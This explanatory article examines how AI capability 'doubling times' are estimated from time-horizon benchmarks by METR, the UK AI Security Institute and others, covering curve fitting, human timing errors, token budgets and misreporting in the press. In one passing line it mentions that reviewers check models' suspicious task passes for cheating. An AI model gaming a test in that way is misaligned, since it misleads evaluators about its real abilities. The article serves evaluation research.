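# How much to trust very short doubling times for AI capabilities estimated from benchmarks

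## What is being claimed when AI capability is said to double every few months?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, at first did little more than answer questions. Developers now also run them as agents, inside software called a scaffold that gives the model tools such as a command line and lets it take many steps towards a goal on its own. The usual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, suit agents badly, since a score of 85% on exam questions gives little idea of whether a model could complete an afternoon's programming work. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, therefore measured the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for them. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that this length had doubled about every seven months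 since 2019.

Other groups soon applied the method to hacking, and their doubling times range from 4.7 to 9.8 months. These figures now appear in press releases and policy briefs, often shortened to the claim that AI capabilities double every few months. Strictly speaking, capability cannot double, because it has no unit. The doubling time describes growth in a number of minutes, and its meaning depends on which tasks were used, how reliably they had to be done, which models were tested, which years were covered and how much was spent.

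### AISI's 4.7 months, piece by piece

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government organisation that has tested advanced AI models since 2023. Its May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The post is a useful example because it states most of the conditions behind that figure.

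The tasks come from AISI's "narrow cyber suite". A task suite is the collection of tasks that researchers use to estimate a time horizon. In this suite, each task is a self-contained exercise in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Some tasks involve websites, and others involve reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post from the summer of 2026, puts the full suite at 96 tasks. AISI sorted a subset of 70 by difficulty: 18 for people with a technical background but little security training, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten years, and only 8 for experts with more than ten.

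A real break-in combines many such steps across a network. AISI tests this separately, on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. In May 2026 it had two, too few to estimate a horizon, so the 4.7-month doubling time applies only to the isolated exercises.

Every task is assigned a human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to do it, measured or estimated. AISI timed people on a little over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low. Six of its tasks have human times of eight hours or more, and the longest is twelve hours. METR relies more on measured times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, has them attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful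 times. These people start without knowing the code, as a freelancer or new hire would. Somebody who already knew it would be quicker, so METR's "two-hour task" may take much less than two hours for the person whose job it is.

Models, too, generally succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its estimated chance of success falls to a chosen level. METR and AISI estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's results. AISI used a level of 80% for its 4.7-month doubling time. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2025, with a horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model should succeed four times in five on hacking tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite.

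The 16 minutes measure how long the task takes people, not how long the model works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they get right. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The success rate is an average, and a model can do much better on some tasks than on others of similar length. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

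Most published time horizons use a 50% success rate, which is a low bar for work anyone would want to delegate. The 80% horizon is necessarily shorter, by a factor of about five in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, though the two horizons grew at a similar pace. A fivefold gap is about 2.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, models could do at 80% reliability what earlier models had done at 50% about 16 months before.

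The estimates also depend on the token budget, which is the most text a model may process in one attempt at a task, counted in word fragments called tokens. AISI gave models a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It deliberately kept the cap low, partly to compare older and newer models on equal terms, and partly because without the cap the newest models solve too much of the suite for AISI to estimate a horizon. AISI says the cap understates what a model could do with more tokens.

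Finally, AISI takes the frontier models (those among the most capable when they were released), plots their horizons against their release dates, and fits an exponential curve. The 4.7 months is the time the horizon takes to double on that curve.

### From a slope to a doubling time

An exponential curve turns into a straight line once one takes logarithms. Write *h* for the horizon of a frontier model and *t* for its release date, in months. The fit is then

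ln *h* = *a* + *b* · *t*

where the slope *b* is the amount by which ln *h* rises each month. The horizon has doubled when ln *h* has gone up by ln 2, about 0.693. So

doubling time = ln 2 / *b*

A slope of 0.147 per month gives 4.7 months, and a slope of 0.087 gives eight.

The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the doubling time in months. AISI's earlier estimate of eight months means 2.8-fold growth a year. A doubling time of 4.7 months means 5.9-fold growth, and the 4.2 months AISI calculated for software tasks means 7.2-fold. A half-month difference matters far more when doubling times are short. Going from 4.7 to 4.2 months raises the yearly factor from 5.9 to 7.2, while going from 8.5 to 8 raises it from 2.7 to 2.8. The growth rate in doublings per month is often cleaner for comparisons. It rises 70%, from 0.125 to 0.213, when the doubling time falls from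 eight months to 4.7.

The slope depends only on the ratios between horizons, so doubling times are in one respect more robust than the horizons themselves. If AISI's experts had overestimated every human time by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long and *a* would change, but *b* would not. An error that grows with task length does change *b*. Suppose the experts got ten-minute tasks right but estimated ten hours for tasks that really take five. Progress from the ten-minute tasks to the long ones would then look like 5.9 doublings when it was really 4.9, and a true doubling time of 5.7 months would come out as 4.7. AISI has the fewest human timings for long tasks.

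### What hangs on the difference

Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes to one of 40 hours, a working week, would take a 150-fold increase, or 7.2 doublings. That is 34 months if each doubling takes 4.7 months, and 58 months if each takes eight. Counting from the model's release in September 2025, the horizon would reach 40 hours in the summer of 2028 at the faster rate and in the summer of 2030 at the slower one. Those two years matter to somebody deciding how quickly a hospital or a water company has to replace its old software.

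The estimate also depends on the starting point, and Sonnet 4.5 is not an ideal one, because AISI ranks it below the cyber frontier of its day. The frontier was much higher a few months later. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, also from the summer of 2026, puts the 80% horizon at the frontier at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Going from two hours to a 40-hour working week takes 4.3 doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate and 35 at the slow one. Going from 14 hours takes 1.5 doublings, or seven months and twelve. Estimates of when AI will manage a week-long hacking task can therefore range from seven months to nearly three years using AISI's figures alone, before accounting for statistical error. All of these estimates also assume that the trend continues well beyond the longest task in the suite.

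### How eight months became 4.7

AISI's earlier estimate, a doubling time of eight months, appeared in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in November 2025. The horizon there is the task length at which models succeed 50% of the time, and all the human times are experts' estimates. It rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. Growth from ten minutes to exactly an hour would be only 2.6 doublings in about 29 months, or one every eleven months, so the eight-month figure must depend heavily on how far below ten minutes the horizon started and how far above an hour it ended. AISI called eight months "an estimated upper bound", which allowed for faster growth.

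The February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months is not directly comparable with this estimate of eight months, made three months earlier. The later estimate uses 80% reliability, though AISI says the earlier figure was eight months at either level, and people had by then timed part of the suite. Most importantly, its data begin in late 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Some of the drop may come from leaving out 2023 and most of 2024, rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress between the two estimates.

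Two more models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, followed in April 2026. Both were far above either trend, but AISI could not establish how far. Even under the token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the suite had no tasks hard enough to measure its limit. AISI left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

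As a check, AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software results. Starting from o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, it got 4.2 months at 80% reliability, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. The calculation and the choice of start date were AISI's, not METR's. METR's own estimate covers the whole period since 2019. After enlarging its task suite in January 2026, METR (2026) combined the new horizons with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and got a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. The underlying data have grown since the first paper, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models.

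AISI's latest revision concerns the token budget. For models from the preceding year, AISI found that the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, which makes the doubling time about three eighths shorter. AISI concluded that the doubling rate is "partly a consequence of the compute budget used in the evaluation". This is a large concession, because the figure had circulated for months as the speed of AI progress in hacking. The revision points towards faster growth.

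### Peters and Lyptus

Two studies of hacking come from outside government. Sean Peters, a software engineer, did the first as a hobby, at his own expense, and published it in July 2025. He used 552 tasks from five benchmarks. CyBashBench, which he wrote himself, has 200 tasks and NL2Bash has 162, all of them short terminal commands. The other three benchmarks collect capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. InterCode-CTF has 100 exercises for beginners, NYU CTF Bench has 50 from university contests, and CyBench has 40 from international contests. The first team to solve the hardest CyBench exercise took 25 hours.

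Those first-solve times for CyBench are the only human times in the study based on actual records. Peters estimated the others, mostly with help from an AI model, and he says he relied on it more for longer and more complex tasks. Each model got one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 uses of its tools on the capture-the-flag exercises. He tested nine models and fitted the trend to the seven he classed as state of the art. Those seven include none between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, because companies had withdrawn models such as GPT-4 that he would have liked to include.

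The estimated doubling time was about five months, and the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Peters wrote that the horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. By the formula above, a week of 168 hours is 10.7 doublings away, which would take four and a half years at five months per doubling. A little over five years implies a doubling time closer to 5.8 months. He called the work a rough research note, so "about five months" should probably be read as loose enough to include 5.8.

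In late 2025, Peters and Jack Payne described plans to repair the study by running several attempts per task, having a security professional estimate human times, testing more models, and adding two benchmarks, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, that use weaknesses in real software. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, appears to carry out that plan. It uses the same five benchmarks plus those two, and ten security professionals helped to set the human times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, on the study's 291 tasks, the 50% horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens per task, the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, have horizons of about three hours. When GPT-5.3 Codex is given ten million tokens, its horizon rises from 3.1 hours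 to 10.5, equivalent to ten months of progress at the recent rate.

The two studies disagree about the long-run doubling time, although both trends start with GPT-2 in 2019, follow METR's method and share benchmarks. Peters gives five months and Lyptus gives 9.8. Peters's trend reaches six minutes in June 2025. Extended backwards at five months per doubling, it implies a horizon of about three hundredths of a second in November 2019, his date for GPT-2, which is well below the half-second that his shortest tasks take. Lyptus puts GPT-2 at 30 seconds, nearly a thousand times higher. By February 2026, Peters's trend would reach 18 minutes, against Lyptus's three hours, a gap of only about tenfold. Most of the disagreement about the speed of progress since 2019 therefore comes from different estimates of how good GPT-2 was at hacking. Peters assigned the two oldest models a zero on every capture-the-flag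 task, which he thought a fair assessment. His trend fits its seven points closely, with an R² of 0.94, but that does not show that the GPT-2 estimate is right.

Calculating a doubling time across the two studies would be just as wrong. Going from six minutes in mid-2025 to three hours eight months later would mean a doubling every 1.6 months, which neither study supports. The human times and the models' budget limits had both changed between the studies.

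### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Domain | Reliability | Time window | Models and tasks | Budget per attempt | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* | software | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | 12 models, over 100 tasks | – | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Peters, July 2025 | hacking | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | 7 models, 552 tasks | 15 or 25 tool calls on the contest tasks | about 5 months | 5.3-fold |
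| AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 50%, same result at 80% | early 2023 to mid-2025 | very few models, AISI's cyber suite | – | 8 months, as an upper bound | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | hacking | 80% | late 2024 to February 2026 | few models, narrow cyber suite (96 tasks by summer 2026) | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months, since exceeded by two models | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, May 2026, from METR's data | software | 80% | late 2024 onwards | METR's frontier models and task suite | METR's own limits | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
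| Lyptus, 2026, as reported by The Decoder | hacking | 50% | 2019 to early 2026 | GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, 291 tasks | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, 2026, as reported by The Decoder | hacking | 50% | 2024 to early 2026 | recent models only, 291 tasks | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

These rows amount to fewer than seven independent measurements. They all use METR's method, AISI took its 4.2 months from METR's results, and Lyptus reused Peters's benchmarks. Many of the same models from the same few companies also appear throughout. Agreement between the rows is some evidence that no single task suite produces the effect, but it is much weaker evidence against a fault in the method, because such a fault would affect every row.

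The three time windows that start in 2024 give doubling times of 4.2 to 5.7 months. Those that start earlier give 7 to 9.8 months, except for Peters.

### What gets lost in retelling

AISI measures the length of a self-contained hacking exercise by how long it takes a human. Its main claim is that the length of exercise the best models would solve four times in five, using a simple scaffold and no more than 2.5 million tokens, doubled about every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. This estimate comes from a curve through a small number of models, which AISI warned is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". AISI had also told readers of the *Trends Report* not to treat its findings as a forecast.

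The UK government's own press release for that report said that the duration of "some cyber tasks" was "roughly doubling every eight months". "Some" and "roughly" are fair, but the release already leaves out the 50% reliability and the upper bound. The present tense does more harm than either omission, because "is doubling" suggests a standing rate that readers will naturally carry forward, while "had doubled" would refer only to a past period. AISI made the same mistake in the *Trends Report*.

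*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a brief for American policymakers from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), attributes to the UK government the view that capabilities "are doubling every four months", compared with every eight months previously. It gives no task suite, reliability level or token budget for this claim. If the four months is AISI's 4.7 with the decimal cut off, rounding down alone raises the implied yearly growth from 5.9-fold to eightfold.

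The more dramatic framing came from trade publications. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reported AISI's two figures correctly, then compared them with the doubling of transistor density every two years and wrote of a shift in "the physics of technological risk". As the article notes, Moore's law held for decades, and four decades at that pace make twenty doublings. AISI's record from late 2024 to February 2026 covers between three and four. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the passage from AISI at length and intact, but the headline refers to projections, and AISI had said its curve was not a projection. A reader who sees only the headline will conclude that the experts made a forecast and that AI beat it.

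The doubling time can also change when others report it. In November 2026, METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on work that bears on AI research itself. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), following a story in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite and that some are more open-ended. It also gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but METR's original figure was seven months. Four months fits only later estimates for recent models, such as AISI's 4.2.

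## How is one model's time horizon calculated, and how firm is it?

Each point on these trends is an estimate of one model's horizon, with its own error. METR has published the most about how it makes these estimates. In March 2026, it estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest model it had measured. That same month, it published Alexander Barry's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), in which other reasonable calculations gave the same model a horizon below eight hours.

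### From attempts to a curve

METR's current suite has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take people seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 157 come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning and security tasks, which take people from a minute to about 30 hours. The remaining five are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, and METR counts each as taking a person eight hours.

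A model attempts every task several times, usually eight in earlier tests and six under METR's current procedure. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark from human results. On RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating and re-score them where necessary.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

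*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* · (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, and *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. The formula is easier to read as odds:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, halving a task's length doubles the odds of success, but if *β* is 0.5, the length has to be cut to a quarter to double them.

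METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Some tasks are closely related, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can do one can often do the rest. METR therefore sorts the suite into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

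The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so (*h* / *t*)^*β* has to equal 4, which gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours and METR's results imply a *β* of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) hours, which is about 1.2 hours, or 71 minutes. The same curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. A model with the same 50% horizon and a *β* of 1 would have an 80% horizon of three hours.

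Two numbers therefore describe the whole curve, and METR does not measure the 80% horizon separately. One odd consequence is that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model does better on very long tasks, because the extra successes make the fitted curve shallower. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the original time horizon paper, pointed this out in a January 2026 note (METR, 2026).

METR uses a bootstrap to estimate how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. It draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. The resulting 95% intervals usually extend about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value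 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Much of this error is shared across models, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's estimated horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon.

Running more attempts at each task does little to narrow the interval. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, the Berkeley statisticians who re-analysed METR's data in October 2026, found that a model's attempts at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. A model that passes a task once will probably pass it again, so eight attempts at one task give much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

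### A mistake, and the trouble with easy tasks

Until 3 March 2026, METR's published horizons contained a mistake. The fitting procedure included regularisation, a standard technique that pulls an estimate towards zero to limit the influence of thin data. This made *β* too small and every curve too shallow. Strong models pass most of the suite, and a flatter curve through their results falls to 50% only at longer task lengths, so their horizons were too long. For weak models, which fail most of the suite, flattening the curve moved the 50% point towards shorter tasks. Progress therefore looked slightly faster than it was. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling.

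Barry found a related weakness in the logistic curve. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them, and maximum likelihood fitting gives these unexpected failures heavy weight. A failure adds 0.7 to the logarithmic penalty that the method minimizes if the curve gave it a 50% chance, but 6.9 if the curve gave it a one in a thousand chance. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve. There are also no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve at the long end.

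To show the size of the effect, Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A measure clearly has a problem if a better record can lower the score. However, the 50% horizon fell substantially only for Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

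Barry then tried eleven other curves and fitting methods. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, because anyone occasionally fails a trivial task. Several have thicker tails, which give a higher probability of failing easy tasks. Others drop the formula and average the success rate over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The resulting estimates mostly stay within METR's published intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

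To compare the curves, Barry hid one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and checked its predictions against the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same slope *β* for every model predicted best, but several others, including METR's standard curve, did almost as well. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison between the shared slope and METR's separate slopes. The shared slope was more accurate on 11 of 12 measures, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

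If every model has the same *β*, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for all of them, so the two have exactly the same doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted a separate *β* for each model and found doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. This agreement mostly shows that *β* did not drift much between 2019 and 2025, so it is not much of a check on the trend.

### Errors in the human times

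The calculation so far treats each task's human time as exact. For HCAST, METR hired professionals, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for success and speed. In the original study, METR used only the 286 of about 460 attempts that succeeded and had no other problems. METR's own staff did the single-step tasks on a web page with a more precise timer. METR has no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and relies on an expert's estimate for each.

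Barry measured how far off these times are likely to be. Tasks with several successful timings show how much people differ, and tasks with both an estimate and timings show how accurate the estimates are. About 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. So a task that METR estimates at four hours could easily take one hour, or 16. Averaging four successful timings reduces the factor of three to less than two.

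Some tasks are among the longest in the suite only because somebody worked slowly or guessed high. With errors this large, the longest listed times are therefore probably too long on average, and a strong model gets too much credit for passing those tasks. At the 80% level, the errors have the opposite effect. Some tasks with short listed times are really long, and when a model fails them, its success rate seems to drop below 80% at too short a task length.

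As a simple correction, Barry treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, and some still exceeded eight hours, so a few tasks with grossly overestimated lengths cannot explain the long horizons.

The other correction is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". The errors in the human times are unknown, so they can't be removed directly. Barry instead added random errors of various sizes, with 200 simulated datasets for each size, and observed how the horizons changed. Extending that relationship back to zero error gives an estimate of the horizon that error-free human times would produce. In METR's results, the correction cuts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36% under the standard fit but by only 6% under the shared slope.

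| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours | about 1 h 10 min |
| Standard fit, if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Standard fit, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Same slope for all models, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |

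After the correction, the two fits' 50% horizons differ by only 13 minutes, which suggests that noise in the human times causes much of their disagreement. (Using only METR's private tasks, which is also defensible, gives 7 hours 11 minutes before any correction for noise.) But the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes grew by 150%. He could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50% horizon.

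METR's averaging also introduces a bias in the other direction, because it includes only successful attempts. On the longest tasks, people often succeed less than half the time. Someone who would have needed 20 hours probably gave up, so the average mostly reflects quicker people. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the listed times for long tasks are too short, in which case METR may be underestimating the pace of progress. When they applied METR's method to the human attempts, the contractors had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. They call this figure artificially low, because many contractors failed for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom or a lack of the right background.

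It is unclear which bias is larger, because most of the longer tasks have no timings. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes the contributor's own task, which no contractor completed, so its length was estimated mainly from the hours a playtester reported. The contributor had recruited the playtester, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor vouches for the honesty of both but does not trust estimates made this way.

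### Witkin's case against the human times

Nathan Witkin thinks these problems are fatal. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay for the AI publication Transformer, he first objects to how METR chose the people it timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and ended up with about three successful timings per HCAST task, often from the same few people. It also paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by taking longer. A bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task.

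Witkin's other main objection is that the contractors were unfamiliar with the work. METR watched 50 of the recordings and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time. METR also found that its own engineers were five to 18 times faster than contractors on problems from METR's code.

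METR did not comment on the essay before it was published, but its publications address most of these points. In a note answering critics in general, Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster than the contractors and says that different timing conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Witkin is right that people who know the work would be faster, and METR agrees.

The argument that hourly pay slowed people down is weaker. The speed bonus for a task equaled the average amount people earned in hourly pay for it. Kwa and colleagues also describe an incentive to hurry, since contractors could gain by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to a task where they expected to earn more. Hourly pay may still have slowed some people down, but it is hard to say that it did so overall.

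Witkin argues that inflated human times make the doubling time look too short. Many readers told him that the inflation stretches the whole scale equally and so doesn't affect the doubling time, but he replies that it is uneven. Tasks that take seconds cannot get much shorter, whereas a specialist might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the listed time. More accurate human times would therefore shrink the top of the scale and lengthen the doubling time.

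For the trend since 2019, this is a good argument. METR's own staff timed the single-step tasks, which largely determine the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, while contractors timed most of the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 at two seconds and OpenAI's o3 at 110 minutes, a difference of 11.7 doublings. If the contractors' times are five times too long, only 9.4 of those doublings are real, and the doubling time rises from 207 days to about 260. If they are 18 times too long, it rises to about 320 days. These corrections are probably larger than needed, since METR designed its HCAST tasks to require little background knowledge, unlike repairs to somebody else's code.

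For recent models, whose horizons are all well above a minute, the little evidence there is contradicts Witkin. In METR's comparison, familiarity saved proportionally more time on the shortest jobs. Three problems that each took its engineers five minutes took contractors 69 to 93 minutes, 14 to 19 times as long. A problem that took an engineer 20 minutes took a contractor 113, less than six times as long, though the contractor's solution was poor.

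The same thing happened on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Its human times are guesses of how long each repair would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR had contractors try six of the tasks. Four with a typical guessed time of about four minutes took them 33 minutes on average, while two with a guessed time of about two hours took them just over two hours. Using the guesses, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. Measuring against people who know the code seems to make recent progress look faster. Ten problems are a small sample, and the guesses may just have been bad, but Witkin has no measurements that point the other way.

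Witkin is also right that METR's intervals leave out errors in the human times, as Barry confirms. But in his replies to readers at Transformer, he concludes that the graph should not change anyone's views and only confirms that AI is getting better at software engineering, which he thinks nobody doubts. This goes too far, because the horizon grew about 3,300-fold from GPT-2 to o3. Even if every contractor time were 18 times too long, more than 180-fold growth would remain. The errors Witkin describes could add months to the long-run doubling time, but they could not produce the trend.

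### When a tenfold increase is a small step

Even with perfect human times, there would be the question of whether human time is a good guide to what AI models find difficult. METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, *f*, that is the same for every model:

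ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *α* is the model's ability. In a fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, inferred from which models pass it. This approach is called item-response theory and is commonly used to analyze school exams.

Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans predicts well how difficult it is for models. Between two and 30 minutes, however, difficulty barely rises with human time, so a model that can do half of the three-minute tasks needs only a small improvement to do half of the 30-minute ones, and its horizon then grows tenfold. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, and it has the same height on METR's plot, but the model has to improve much more because difficulty rises steeply over that range.

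Both versions of the new method predicted hidden results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and the new method puts some of their horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same horizons, so the flat stretch explains little of the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6.

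Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each model's ability instead of its horizon, rescaled to fit METR's axis, they got almost exactly METR's plot, with an R² of 0.996. The abilities matched METR's horizons better than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. They attribute this to METR's calculation using a model's results on every task, so that a flat stretch in one part of the suite barely affects it. METR's numbers may therefore be closer to a general ability score, expressed in minutes, than to a literal task length.

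This makes the trend more credible, since it means that the flat stretch did not create METR's steady growth, but it also makes the minutes harder to take literally. Extrapolation becomes riskier too, because there is no particular reason for difficulty to keep rising evenly with human time beyond the longest tasks in the suite. If week-long tasks were hardly harder than two-day tasks, horizons could shoot up with little improvement in the models. If they were much harder, horizons could stall while the models kept improving.

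### Which errors change the doubling time

As with AISI's expert estimates, an error that is the same for every model leaves the doubling time alone, while one that grows with capability changes it. METR's choice of average does no harm in this respect: the ordinary average would make human times about 25% longer than the geometric mean does, without making the trend steeper. One formula covers both cases:

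measured *h* = *c* · (true *h*)^(1 + *k*)

The constant *c* doesn't change the slope, but *k* multiplies it by 1 + *k* and divides the doubling time by the same factor. If *k* is 0.1, tenfold growth looks like 12.6-fold growth, and a true doubling time of 5.2 months looks like 4.7 months.

Over a long forecast, an error in the doubling time matters much more than an error in the horizons. Kwa and colleagues start from a horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. If all the horizons are twice as long as they should be, that date moves 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time is twice as long, the date moves 4.8 years later.

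Kwa and colleagues also tested the effect of random errors in the human times. They multiplied each time by a random factor based on the real spread of timings, and the long-run trend barely changed. But this test only covers errors that are independent from task to task, so it would not detect a tendency for long tasks to have inflated times. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such an error could have led METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

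Errors in a single model's horizon affect short trends the most. Suppose a model's horizon is four doublings above that of a model released 16 months earlier, for a doubling time of four months. If Barry's 36% correction applies only to the newer model, the gap shrinks by 0.64 of a doubling and the doubling time becomes 4.8 months. The same correction at the end of an 80-month trend would change a doubling time of seven months to only 7.4. If the longest human times are too short, as Kwa and colleagues suspect, correcting them would shorten both doubling times instead.

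## What happens when models solve almost every task?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too high for it to measure how capable they are. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, is the usual example. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and differences that small could be random noise. Measurements of time horizons are also limited by the test, because although a horizon has no maximum, nobody can measure one far beyond the longest tasks people have written for it. METR's estimates, for example, become unreliable well below the length of its longest task, which takes people about 30 hours.

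### A curve needs failures

Estimating an 80% horizon requires tasks that the model fails about one time in five. If the model passes every task, a larger *h* always makes its results more probable under the logistic curve, so no finite value of *h* fits best.

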